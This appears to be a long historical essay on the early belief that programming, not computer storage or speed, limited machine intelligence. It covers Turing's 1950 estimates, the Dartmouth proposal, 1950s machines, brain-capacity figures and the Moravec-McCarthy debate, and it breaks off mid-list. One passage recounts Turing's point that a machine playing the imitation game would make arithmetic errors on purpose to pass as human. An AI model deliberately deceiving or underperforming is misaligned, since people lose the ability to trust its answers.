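# The early belief that programming, not computer capacity, limited machine intelligence

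## The claim, and the machines it was made about

Several founders of artificial intelligence research in the 1950s believed that computers were powerful enough for the task, or soon would be, and that the missing part was the program. In one well-known statement of this belief, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind*, Alan Turing (1950) asked whether a computer could converse by typed messages well enough to pass for a person, and called the problem "mainly one of programming". Turing, a British mathematician, had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, and by 1950 he was at Manchester University, which had one of the first working examples.

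The second statement comes from a plan, dated 31 August 1955, for a workshop at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, the following summer. The mathematicians John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky signed it with Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester, an engineer at IBM. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), they wrote that the "major obstacle" was people's inability to write programs that made full use of existing machines.

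Both statements acknowledge that hardware mattered. Turing expected that engineers would have to improve their machines, and thought it unlikely that the improvements would fall short. The Dartmouth proposal allowed that computers might be too slow and too small for many of the brain's higher functions. Both held that programming was the bigger obstacle, and whether that is true depends on the machine's memory and speed, the length of the program, and what the machine has to do to succeed.

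### What the machine had to do

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to argue about, so he replaced it with a game. In the first version, an interrogator sits in a separate room from a man and a woman, exchanges typed messages with them and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. A few pages later, a man takes the woman's part, and "imitation game" now usually means a contest between a machine and a person.

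He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. The machine would therefore have to fool the interrogator at least three times in ten. This is a much lower standard than being indistinguishable from a person, which would leave the interrogator guessing, with a 50 per cent chance of being right.

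The typed messages keep voice, looks and strength out of the contest. They also reduce the speed the machine needs, since it only has to answer as fast as a person at a teleprinter. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and gets the answer 105621 after about thirty seconds. The correct sum is 105721. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

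### Store, speed and program

A digital computer, as Turing describes it, has three parts. The store holds information, including the machine's instructions, as numbers. The executive unit carries out single operations, such as adding two numbers. The control makes sure the machine follows its instructions in the right order. In Turing's example instruction, 6809430217, the first eight digits name two places in the store, 6809 and 4302, and the last two, 17, are the code for adding the numbers in those places and putting the result back in the second. Other instructions make the control jump to a different instruction if a certain place holds a zero, which lets a machine repeat a few lines until some condition holds. A program is the whole table of instructions for a particular job, and speed is the number of operations the machine carries out per second.

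Storage capacity needs more care, because Turing defined it by counting states. He treated a computer as a machine that jumps from one definite state to another with nothing in between. His toy case is a wheel that clicks round through three positions, so it has three states. The storage capacity is the logarithm to base two of the number of states:

C = log₂ N

The three-state wheel has a capacity of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 binary digits (bits). A store made of *n* two-way switches can be in 2ⁿ states, so its capacity is *n* bits. Because capacity is a logarithm, joining two machines adds their capacities while multiplying their numbers of states.

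To convey the size of a real machine, Turing imagined a human clerk with 100 sheets of paper, each with room for 50 lines of 30 decimal digits. The sheets hold 150,000 digits, so they have 10^150,000 possible states. Each decimal digit is worth log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, which gives the paper a capacity of roughly 498,000 bits. The Manchester machine had about 2^165,000 states and therefore a capacity of about 165,000 bits, which is about a third of the clerk's paper, or 33 sheets.

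A single figure for capacity hides differences in speed within the store, though. For the Manchester machine, Turing listed 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 bits, eight electronic tubes of 1,280 and about 300 bits of miscellaneous storage, a total of 174,380. (His rounder figure of 165,000 is close to the capacity of the magnetic tracks alone.) The tracks were on a slow rotating drum. Only the tubes came close to the speed of the calculation, and they held about 6 per cent of the total.

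### One machine for every job

The belief that programming was the limit on machine intelligence rests on a theoretical result that Turing called universality. A discrete-state machine moves in jumps from one definite state to another. Given a complete table of which state follows from each state and input, a digital computer can calculate what such a machine will do next. If the computer has enough storage and calculates quickly enough, it can take the machine's place in the imitation game, and no interrogator will be able to tell them apart. The same computer can mimic another machine with a new program, so nobody has to build new hardware.

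The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing* shows that the stored program was a practical change as well as a theoretical one. Colossus, the British wartime codebreaking computer, and the American ENIAC, completed in 1945, did not store programs in memory. To give either a new task, an operator had to rearrange plugs and switches. In a stored-program computer, the operator changes numbers in memory instead. In 1948 Turing wrote that the engineering problem of producing various machines for various jobs is replaced by the "office work" of programming one universal machine. Machines at the University of Manchester were soon programmed to search for Mersenne primes and to trace light rays for lens designers. Their commercial successor was solving mate-in-two chess problems by November 1951 and playing complete games of draughts by the summer of 1952.

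Universality also let Turing restate his question in a form that engineers could work on. He asked whether one particular digital computer, given adequate storage, a suitable increase in speed and an appropriate program, could play the imitation game satisfactorily. The belief rests on these three conditions. Anyone who thinks the first two are met, or soon will be, must conclude that only the program is missing.

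The theorem guarantees that some amount of storage and some speed will be enough, but it does not specify how much. The full table for the Manchester machine itself would need at least 2^165,000 rows, which nobody could write down, so mimicry is only practical where a much shorter description exists. Universality also does not prove that a brain is a discrete-state machine. Turing agreed that it is not, since a small error in the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference to what follows. He replied that the interrogator could not exploit this difference. If asked for the value of π, a digital computer imitating a continuous machine could answer 3.13, 3.14 or 3.15 at random with suitable probabilities and be no easier to catch. This reply is plausible for small errors in arithmetic, but whether it holds for a whole conversation is an empirical question that no one could test in 1950.

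### The machines of 1948 to 1956

The first stored-program electronic computer to work was built to test a memory. F. C. Williams and Tom Kilburn at Manchester had found a way to store digits as spots of electric charge on the screen of a cathode-ray tube. The charge leaked away in about a fifth of a second, so the circuits had to keep refreshing it, and the engineers built a small computer, nicknamed the Baby, to find out whether the tubes would stand up to continuous use. Lavington's *A History of Manchester Computers* (1975) gives it a main store of 32 words of 32 digits, or 1,024 bits, and a time of 1.2 milliseconds per instruction. On 21 June 1948 it factored a number in about 52 minutes, executing some 3.5 million operations, according to *Manchester University "Baby" Computer and its Derivatives, 1948-1951*, on the engineering-history wiki ETHW. A person with a calculator would need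 months to do the same work. The published speeds do not quite agree. Executing 3.5 million operations in 52 minutes requires over 1,100 a second, while 1.2 milliseconds each allows about 830, and Swansea University's *Manchester Baby* gives the machine's usual speed as around 100.

The machine in Turing's article was presumably the Manchester Mark 1 of 1949, the Baby's enlarged successor, since it had the magnetic drum. According to the University of Manchester's *Mark 1 Story*, it was last used in the summer of 1950, before the article appeared in *Mind*. The commercial version, the Ferranti Mark 1, arrived in February 1951.

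Rochester's machine was the IBM 701, which he had designed with another engineer and which the Dartmouth proposal describes as "in wide use today". *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems*, a 1955 catalogue of American computers, lists nineteen produced, all still running. An addition took 60 microseconds and a multiplication 444, which agrees with the speeds in IBM's company history, more than 16,000 additions or 2,000 multiplications a second. According to the Computer History Museum's *Type 706 Williams-Kilburn tube electrostatic memory prototype*, the basic storage unit had 72 tubes of 1,024 bits each, or 73,728 bits in total.

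| Machine | Date | Fast store (bits) | Drum (bits) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Baby | first ran June 1948 | 1,024 | none | about 1.2 milliseconds per instruction |
| Manchester Mark 1 | 1949 | 10,240 | 163,840 | "one of the slower" machines, to Turing |
| Institute for Advanced Study computer, Princeton | in use 1951–52 | 40,960 | 81,920 | addition 31 microseconds, multiplication 620 |
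| IBM 701 | 1952 | 73,728, or double with extra units | 294,912 or more | addition 60 microseconds, multiplication 444 |
| IBM 704 | announced 1954 | 294,912 | 294,912 or more | multiplication 228 microseconds |

The fast store grew 72-fold in about four years, from the Baby to the 701, which gave observers some reason to expect engineers to keep solving the hardware problems. Rochester's own change of mind fits this reading. In a review of 1949 for radio engineers, quoted by ETHW, he called memory the "most difficult problem" in building large computers. Five years later, when his own machine had working memory tubes and more reliable magnetic cores were replacing them, he put his name to a document that ranked programming first among the obstacles to machine intelligence. The two remarks do not strictly conflict, since the first is about building computers and the second about making them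 intelligent, but the difficulty he stressed had shifted from memory to programming.

Turing also knew hardware well. Jim Wilkinson, who worked with him at the National Physical Laboratory in London, remembered him as "obsessed with the idea of speed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Turing's 1945 design for a computer called for a fast memory roughly the size of an early Macintosh's, and a cut-down version, the Pilot Model ACE, was the fastest computer in the world for some time after May 1950. So he was not undervaluing speed when he wrote that machines probably did not need to be any faster for the imitation game.

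Larger storage was still much slower to access. The 701 took 12 microseconds to read a word from its tubes, but an average of 50,000 microseconds to find the first word of a group on its drum, some four thousand times longer. A reel on the larger of its tape units held 900,000 words of 36 bits, and an installation could have up to ten tapes, for a total of 324 million bits. That was about a third of what Turing wanted for the imitation game. But at 400 microseconds a word, reading one full reel took six minutes, longer than the five minutes of questioning in Turing's game.

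According to *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems*, an IBM 701 on a single eight-hour shift kept between 15 and 25 programmers busy, with the higher number for installations that seldom ran the same problem twice. The basic system rented for $17,500 a month. United Aircraft had 35 programmers and 35 operators for one 701 and six smaller calculators. In ordinary scientific work, programmers often were the scarce resource, and whoever ran such an installation would have found that easy to believe. That does not show that the same was true of machine intelligence, which no installation had seriously tried to program.

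### Three meanings of "limit"

To say that programming, and not the computer, limits machine intelligence is to compare at least three different costs.

Compute is an amount of calculation, now usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers whose decimal point can move. (The 701 had no circuits for these operations and did them with a subroutine, so speeds from the period are for simpler arithmetic.) Running compute is the calculation needed to operate a finished program, which also needs enough memory to hold the program and the knowledge it uses. Training compute is the calculation used to produce the program by letting a machine learn from data or experience. Programming effort is the human labour of writing the program by hand.

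Finding a program can take far more work than running it. A table of the best reply to each opening in draughts takes almost no time to consult, but working out those replies may take a machine weeks or an expert years. So a computer can be large enough to run an intelligent program but far too small to find one. Later writers speak of a hardware overhang when the machines are already adequate and only the program is missing. In effect, the founders believed that they were in one or about to be.

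Turing estimated that running the program would take a store of about 10^9 bits, and he thought that machines were probably already fast enough. He estimated that writing it would take about sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years. McCarthy and colleagues also assessed computer capacity and programming, but gave no figures for either.

Turing suggested writing a simple program, a "child machine", and educating it, instead of writing a program for an adult mind. He assumed that this would take a teacher about as much work as educating a human child, but he did not estimate how many operations the machine would have to perform while it learned. The Dartmouth proposal lists nets of artificial neurons and self-improving machines among its topics, but it contains no such estimate either.

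## How much storage Turing thought was needed

Turing's figure of 10^9 binary digits comes from one paragraph near the end of his 1950 article, straight after he says the problem is mainly one of programming. He started with other people's estimates of the human brain's capacity and reduced them in steps, some much better supported than others. He did not use an experiment or derive the figure from the rules of the imitation game.

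### From the brain to 10^9 bits

Turing reported that estimates of the brain's storage capacity varied from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, a hundred-thousand-fold range. He did not give their source. He inclined to the lower values.

He supposed that people use only a very small fraction of this capacity for the higher types of thinking, and that most of the rest probably holds visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 bits to play the game satisfactorily, "at any rate against a blind man".

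Turing specified a blind opponent because his estimate left out visual memory. An interrogator may ask about anything, including what a street looks like from an upstairs window or how to tell two brothers apart by their faces. A sighted competitor can answer from visual memory, but a blind one has much less of it, so a machine competing with him has less to imitate. Turing gave no figure for a sighted opponent, so 10^9 is an upper guess for a somewhat easier version of the game.

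Turing's guess of 10^9 bits is safer if the brain's capacity is near the low end of the range. If the brain holds 10^10 bits, then 10^9 is a tenth of it, which is generous for what Turing called a very small fraction. If it holds 10^15, then 10^9 is one part in a million, and he would need some reason to think that conversation takes up so little. The argument therefore depends mostly on his preference for the low end, for which he gave no reason. He had admitted at the start of the same section that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

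For scale, he noted that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had a capacity of 2 × 10^9 bits, or 250 million characters at eight bits each. His machine would have half that capacity for both its knowledge and its instructions. Half an encyclopaedia is far more written fact than most people can recall on demand, so the comparison makes his figure look less small. It does not show how much storage the skill of conversation needs.

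Turing also thought that 10^7 bits was "a very practicable possibility even by present techniques". The Manchester machine had 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 bits each, and would have needed about 3,900 to store that much. The 10^9 bits he expected within fifty years were a hundred times what he thought engineers could already build, and about six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester machine.

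### Bits, bytes and lost superscripts

A byte is eight bits, so 10^9 bits is 125 megabytes. The 10^7 bits that Turing considered practicable is 1.25 megabytes, slightly less than a 1990s floppy disk could hold.

Many online copies of the article have lost their superscripts, so the storage capacity in the forecast appears as "about 109" instead of about 10⁹, and the brain's capacity appears as "1010 to 1015" instead of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵. Taken literally, 109 binary digits would be about a tenth of the store of the Manchester Baby.

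Jim Gray, an American computer scientist, listed the Turing test among the field's long-range goals in *What Next?* (1999), and reported that Turing had put human memory between 10^12 and 10^15 bytes. Turing's range was in bits, not bytes, and started at 10^10. In bytes it runs from 1.25 × 10^9 to 1.25 × 10^14, so Gray's version is eight times too high at the top and eight hundred times too high at the bottom. Turing preferred the lower end, so Gray's numbers make his choice of 10^9 bits look much more reckless than it was.

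### What Turing said about storage from 1947 to 1951

Turing had given storage more weight three years before the *Mind* article, in a February 1947 lecture on the ACE, the computer he was designing at the National Physical Laboratory. Jack Copeland, who edited the text in *The Essential Turing* (2004), calls it the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Turing spent a large part of it on memory because he thought proper storage was "the key to the problem of the digital computer", and that machines would need much larger capacities than were yet available to show any genuine intelligence. Speed made a machine commercially valuable, he said, but storage was "the more fundamental requirement", because without a large store a machine could do only rather trivial operations.

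Turing wanted storage that was quick to access as well as large. The machine in his theoretical work of 1936 kept everything on one endless tape. If a problem needed three million entries, reaching the next one would mean passing a million others on average. Books are better than scrolls because a reader can open them anywhere, so he imagined a computer that fetched its data from a library. But moving a 200-gram book ten metres every thousandth of a second would use 10^10 watts, about half of Britain's power consumption at the time. Electronic valves respond almost at once, but storing one ordinary novel in them would cost many millions of pounds.

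The ACE's designers had settled on a compromise of 200 tubes of mercury, in which digits travelled as pulses of sound. Each tube held 1,024 bits, for a total of about 200,000, which Turing thought was probably comparable with the memory of a minnow. The average wait for a particular item was about half a millisecond, which careful arrangement could reduce to 150 microseconds.

The lecture already contains most of the reasoning behind the 1950 figure. Turing said the brain's capacity was probably on the order of 10^10 binary digits, most of it probably used for visual impressions and in "other comparatively wasteful ways". He was therefore keeping to an earlier public estimate when he favoured the lower values in 1950. He also thought a few million digits would be enough for some real progress, especially on a limited subject such as chess. With that much memory, researchers could begin experimenting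 with machines that altered their own instructions and learned from experience.

In *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for the laboratory, Turing still held that memory capacity, more than anything else, determines how complex a machine's behaviour can be.

By 1950, Turing thought a store of 10^7 bits was practicable, more than the few million he had asked for in 1947. This probably explains much of the change in emphasis, because once the storage he needed to make a start was within reach, he could turn to the problem that nobody knew what to put in it. He still thought storage mattered, though. In his *Mind* article he answered the complaint that machines show little variety of behaviour by saying that this only meant they had little storage, and added that until fairly recently even a thousand digits had been very rare.

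Turing had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to study its replies and predict its reply to a new number. So a very small store can produce behaviour that an observer cannot predict. The imitation game also calls for a wide variety of sensible behaviour, which the larger store makes possible.

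In his BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing said that existing computers probably lacked the necessary storage capacity, though they might well be fast enough. He thought that imitating anything as complicated as the human brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. He added that a machine of the same size or smaller would do if engineers found better ways to store information, which suggests that by "large" he partly meant physical size.

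Multiplying the 1950 figure of 165,000 bits by a hundred gives 16.5 million bits, or about 2 megabytes, which is a sixtieth of 10^9 bits. The true product is somewhat higher because, according to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), the machine in question by May 1951 was the Ferranti Mark 1, which had a larger drum than its predecessor. But a hundredfold increase would reach 10^9 bits only if the Manchester computer already had 10^7, and it had far less.

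The two figures are compatible, since "at least a hundred times" is a minimum and 10^9 was the most he expected to need. But the smaller figure, from 1951, was for imitating a brain, a harder task than the five minutes of typed conversation for which he gave 10^9 in 1950. He was evidently using very round numbers, and neither figure is accurate to better than a factor of ten or a hundred.

The talk also contains Turing's clearest statement that programming was a more fundamental difficulty than storage. He compared programming a computer to think with writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island. The writer does not have enough paper, and would not know what to write even if he did. The shortage of paper, which stands for limited storage, "could only be a technical or a financial problem".

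In 1947 Turing called storage more fundamental than speed, and by 1951 he was calling the program more fundamental than storage. The two views are consistent if the program ranks first, storage second and speed third. Quoting only the sentence about programming leaves out how much he still expected from the engineers who built the stores.

Turing was more cautious about a harder test. In a radio discussion recorded in January 1952, the mathematician Max Newman asked him about a contest with no questions barred, and Turing said it was at least a hundred years away. He did not say how much storage a machine would need for it.

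### How much a person remembers

Turing took his range from estimates of the brain's storage capacity, so later estimates are a fair check on it. These vary far more widely than the ones he used.

The largest comes from John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician whose group built the Princeton computer. In *The Computer and the Brain*, which he left unfinished when he died and which Yale published in 1958, he treated each of 10^10 nerve cells as a receiver that takes in 14 bits a second. He assumed that nothing is ever truly forgotten and put a lifetime at 60 years, or about 2 × 10^9 seconds:

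14 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^9 = 2.8 × 10^20 bits

That is 280,000 times the top of Turing's range. The estimate covers everything that arrives, on the assumption that the brain keeps all of it. Physical counts of the brain make that assumption very hard to believe.

Physical counts start with neurons or with synapses, the junctions between neurons, whose strength changes as an animal learns. The brain has about 8.6 × 10^10 neurons. If each were a simple on-off switch, the total would be 8.6 × 10^10 bits, fairly close to the end of the range that Turing liked. But most neuroscientists think that long-term memory lies mainly in the synapses, and there are thousands of times more of them. At one bit per synapse, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) arrives at between 10^12 and 10^15 bits. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) allows 7,000 synapses to a neuron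 and 4.7 bits to a synapse:

8.6 × 10^10 × 7,000 × 4.7 ≈ 2.8 × 10^15 bits

A synapse that can settle at any of 26 distinguishable strengths stores log₂ 26 bits, or about 4.7. Turing used the same kind of logarithm for his clicking wheel. Each synapse would have to store a hundred thousand times as much to hold von Neumann's total.

By these counts, Turing was wrong to favor the low end of his range. The synapse figures range from a hundred times his minimum of 10^10 to nearly three times his maximum.

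In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the capacity of human memory from how much people retained, rather than by counting parts of the brain. He drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and later took tests on them. From how far their scores beat guessing, he calculated that they had kept roughly one or two bits for each second of study. A person awake for sixteen hours a day has about 1.5 × 10^9 waking seconds in seventy years, so the total is a few billion bits at most, before any allowance for forgetting. Landauer's estimates were around 10^9 bits.

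This is the same as Turing's figure for the imitation game, although Turing reached it by guesswork and was estimating something else. (*Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* credits Landauer with 10^13 to 10^14 bits. To store that much, a person would have to retain between 7,000 and 70,000 bits in every waking second, which is thousands of times the rate in his experiments.)

A rough estimate of the language a person encounters gives a similar size. According to *Hostages* (2026), a person meets between 10^8 and 10^9 words by adulthood. Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries only about one bit per letter because it is so predictable. An average word with its following space is about six characters, so those words contain between 6 × 10^8 and 6 × 10^9 bits. Nobody remembers all of them word for word, and in 2019 the cognitive scientists Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi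 estimated that an adult has stored only about 1.5 megabytes, or some 12 million bits, in learning a native language, most of it about what words mean.

| Estimate | What it counts | Bits | Multiple of 10^9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1947 | the brain, method not stated | about 10^10 | 10 |
| Turing, 1950 | the range of others' estimates | 10^10 to 10^15 | 10 to 1 million |
| Von Neumann, 1958 | every impression of a lifetime | 2.8 × 10^20 | 280 billion |
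| Landauer, 1986 | what people retain in tests | about 10^9 | 1 |
| *Building Safer AGI* | synapses at one bit each | 10^12 to 10^15 | 1,000 to 1 million |
| *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* | synapses at 4.7 bits each | 2.8 × 10^15 | 2.8 million |

### Why synapses and recall give different answers

The last two kinds of estimate differ by a factor of between a thousand and nearly three million. Much of the gap comes from measuring different quantities. Synapse counts measure storage capacity, which for the 100 sheets of paper Turing gave his imaginary clerk is the same whether they are full or blank. Landauer measured something closer to the writing on the sheets, and only the part the clerk can read back when asked.

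Synapses also do much more than store facts. The same connections that hold memories are used for seeing, walking and breathing, and a computer's designer would count much of that as processor or program. The brain may record the same thing many times, so that it survives the death of individual cells. And learning could hardly fill all the synapses with separate facts, because a person would have to store about 1.9 million new bits in every waking second to reach 2.8 × 10^15 bits in seventy years.

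Recall tests also capture little of a cyclist's sense of balance or a musician's touch, because they measure only what a person can show in an experiment. They also miss the machinery of retrieval, which lets someone answer a new question by combining things learned years apart. Landauer suspected that people retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than the stored information requires. If he was right, the extra synapses are useful, and facts would be harder to use in a machine with just enough room to store them.

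Of the two measures, the imitation game favours the one that gives smaller numbers, because the machine needs only what affects its typed messages. Turing left out visual impressions for this reason. But a machine that held 10^9 bits of facts would also need the skills to use them, and no recall experiment measures how much room those take. The evidence on memory therefore makes 10^9 bits a sensible figure for what a well-informed person knows, but it is much weaker evidence that a complete program for talking like that person would fit in the same space.

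### When computers reached 10^9 bits

Turing's forecast for storage came true almost exactly on time. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) points out that personal computers with a gigabit (128 megabytes) of main memory became common around the end of the millennium. Their hard disks had passed that capacity some years earlier. In 1999, Gray thought the typical computer already had the capacity Turing had asked for, though he estimated that personal computers had a ten-thousandth of the brain's storage, which he put at no more than 10^14 bytes.

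By 2009, about a decade had passed since ordinary desktop computers reached the storage that Turing thought sufficient, but no program had met his forecast. The best result that *Variations of the Turing Test* reported that year was from Elbot, a program that convinced 3 of 12 interrogators, or 25 per cent. The forecast required 30 per cent.

This is roughly what we would expect if the founders were right that the machine was ready and only the program was missing. It also fits a less flattering explanation, that 10^9 bits was too little, or that a program small enough to fit would be too hard for anyone to find. Today's conversational programs do not settle which explanation is right, because the largest have between 10^11 and 10^12 adjustable numbers and take up far more storage than Turing allowed.

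## Whether the machines were fast enough

Turing expected the store to grow several thousandfold, but he thought the machines probably did not need to be any faster. His reason, in the *Mind* article, was that the parts of a machine of the time that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He thought this should provide a "margin of safety" to cover losses of speed "arising in many ways". He did not list the losses, but one must come from using a general-purpose computer, which takes many steps to do a job that a purpose-built circuit does in one.

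### A margin of a thousand

Turing's estimate that machine parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells was about right. A nerve cell needs roughly a millisecond to fire, and an electronic valve of 1950 could switch in about a microsecond. The imitation game also allows slow answers. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness takes 15 seconds to find a one-move checkmate.

Turing's thousandfold figure compared a nerve cell with a valve, but a program runs as a series of instructions, and each instruction switches many valves, some of them one after another. The Manchester Baby took about 1.2 milliseconds per instruction, slightly longer than a nerve cell takes to fire. The IBM 701 added two numbers in 60 microseconds. If a program needs even one instruction to do what a cell does each time it fires, the Baby was no faster than a cell, and the 701 was about seventeen times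 as fast rather than a thousand.

The 701 could do 4.8 million additions in the five minutes of Turing's game. Turing wanted a store of 10^9 bits, and even if engineers had built one as fast as the 701's tube memory, reading through it once would have taken more than five and a half minutes. The program could have read only part of its store before the interrogator had to decide. A good index would have spared it most of the reading, so the program would not necessarily have failed. But a much larger store seems to need a faster machine to make use of it, and Turing expected to need only the store.

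### Ten billion cells at once

Nerve cells also work at the same time, while the computers of the 1950s did essentially one thing after another. Suppose the brain has 10^10 cells, the round number of the period, and that each can act a thousand times a second. A machine whose parts are a thousand times faster, but which does one thing at a time, manages 10^6 actions a second:

10^10 cells × 10^3 actions a second = 10^13

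10^13 ÷ 10^6 = 10^7

The machine is ten million times too slow. Turing's margin is already in this figure, since without it the gap would be 10^10.

Later research found that the brain has about 8.6 × 10^10 neurons, which makes the gap nearly nine times wider. It also found that most neurons fire about once a second or less on average, which makes the gap about a thousand times narrower. But each firing affects thousands of synapses, and if the machine must do something for each of them, the gap is as wide as before.

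Turing did not discuss the objection in his article. He believed that the higher types of thinking use only a very small fraction of the brain's storage, and he could have replied that they also use only a very small fraction of its cells. But if a tenth of the cells were enough, the machine would still be a million times too slow. For the machine to be fast enough, conversation would have to use only a thousand cells at any moment, or one in ten million, and recordings from living brains show far more activity than that.

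Turing's other possible reply is better. The brain may do the job inefficiently, so a machine could get the same answers with much less work. Arithmetic is one such case. A person with 10^10 cells takes half a minute over a sum that the 701 did in 60 microseconds, because the cells are not organised for adding. But people are much worse at arithmetic than at conversation, so arithmetic is the example most favourable to Turing. Nobody in 1950 knew how much of the brain's work in a conversation a clever programmer could leave out, and counting cells cannot settle that question.

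### Von Neumann's comparison

Von Neumann had compared computers and nervous systems for years before he wrote *The Computer and the Brain*. In September 1948 he spoke at a symposium that McCarthy, who was then starting graduate work at the California Institute of Technology, later remembered. McCarthy recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012) that the speakers compared the computer and the brain.

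In the book, von Neumann estimated that artificial components were 10^4 to 10^5 times faster than nerve cells, an even larger advantage than Turing had given them. But he also estimated that nerve cells were smaller and used less energy, by factors of 10^8 to 10^9. Dividing the second advantage by the first, he concluded that brain tissue could perform about 10^4 times as many actions per second as artificial components of the same total volume or power consumption.

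He concluded from this that small, slow, economical parts favour a machine that does very many things at once, while large, fast parts favour one that does a few things in succession. He warned that the two arrangements are not freely interchangeable. Some calculations cannot be split up, because each step needs the result of the one before. Turning a parallel procedure into a serial one takes more memory, because the machine has to store the results of the early steps until the later ones are finished. A serial computer imitating a brain would therefore lack speed and also need extra memory.

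Von Neumann compared components and did not claim to know what the brain did with them. His comparison means that Turing's thousandfold margin is no longer reassuring, but does not show how fast a conversational machine has to be.

### Raw power

Hans Moravec, a doctoral student at McCarthy's own laboratory at Stanford, concluded in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) that the computers used in AI research had about a millionth of the processing power of a human nervous system. He blamed this "abyss" for the field's disappointing progress. He based the comparison on the PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories, which executed about a million instructions a second.

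Moravec reached the factor of a million in two ways, the first based on sight. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated an image as a million points. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as finding edges, and the eye handles about ten images a second. That makes 10,000 simple operations on million-point images every second. A carefully written PDP-10 program took at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points, or about 160 seconds for a million points. The computer was therefore slower by a factor of 1.6 million. Because a program might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture, Moravec cut the estimate to 100,000 PDP-10s for sight alone.

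His second method treats computing as unpredictable change. If a machine can move to any of N equally likely states in a time t, its power is:

log₂ N ÷ t

Moravec's measure of computing power is Turing's storage capacity divided by time. In a microsecond a PDP-10 could execute one of 2^5 instructions on one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 places in memory. That gives 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits a second. Many sequences of instructions differ only in order and give the same result, and after subtracting these Moravec had 8.5 million, which he rounded up to 10^7. For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change every millisecond, which comes to 4 × 10^13 bits a second. That is about four million times the figure for the PDP-10, which Moravec rounded to a million.

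The second method is weaker than the first. Randomly flickering switches would score very high on Moravec's measure without doing any useful work, and real neurons are quiet most of the time, so 4 × 10^13 is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. The agreement between the two methods is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Moravec also calculated that the PDP-10's 100,000 devices, switching every 100 nanoseconds, could reach 10^12 bits a second if someone rewired them for each job. That is one-fortieth of his figure for the brain. By this reckoning, most of the shortage comes from using a machine designed to run any program. He reckoned that sharing the machine with other users and writing in a convenient interpreted language could further reduce the speed available to a researcher, from the original ten million bits a second to 10,000.

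He argued that more power would help researchers find programs as well as run them. He compared AI with the history of flight. Flying is "heartbreakingly difficult" without enough power for the weight, but with enough of it even a roof shingle will fly, so engineers do best to get something into the air and refine it afterwards. With faster computers, researchers could try schemes that were then impractical, compare the results and let the machines do more of the design work.

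### A two-day experiment

The reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), came within weeks. It is unsigned, but the file carries McCarthy's initials and the opinions match those he published later, so he was presumably the author. He doubted the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. He thought existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

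Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known, and that the machines were just too slow to use them. McCarthy called this "simply false", and his best point was a proposed test. If computers lacked only speed, someone could show one understanding a single photograph very slowly. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 would need only 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, to process a picture of a thousand by a thousand points completely. Moravec had already used several times as much computer time. A newer model would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours.

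A slow computer gives the same answer as a fast one, only later, so a known method for seeing would work on one picture if left to run overnight. This is a strong objection to the claim that the programs already existed, but a much weaker one to Moravec's other claim, that researchers need computing power to discover the programs. A researcher who waits two days for each result can try fewer than two hundred ideas a year. McCarthy and Moravec agreed on more than they seemed to, because McCarthy was discussing whether the machine could run the right program, while Moravec was also discussing how anyone would find it.

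### From the retina to the brain

Two decades later Moravec replaced his estimates with one based on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It is one of the best understood pieces of nervous system, and engineers had written robot vision programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, proceeded as follows, with speeds in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

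- A million output cells each report an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
- An efficient vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

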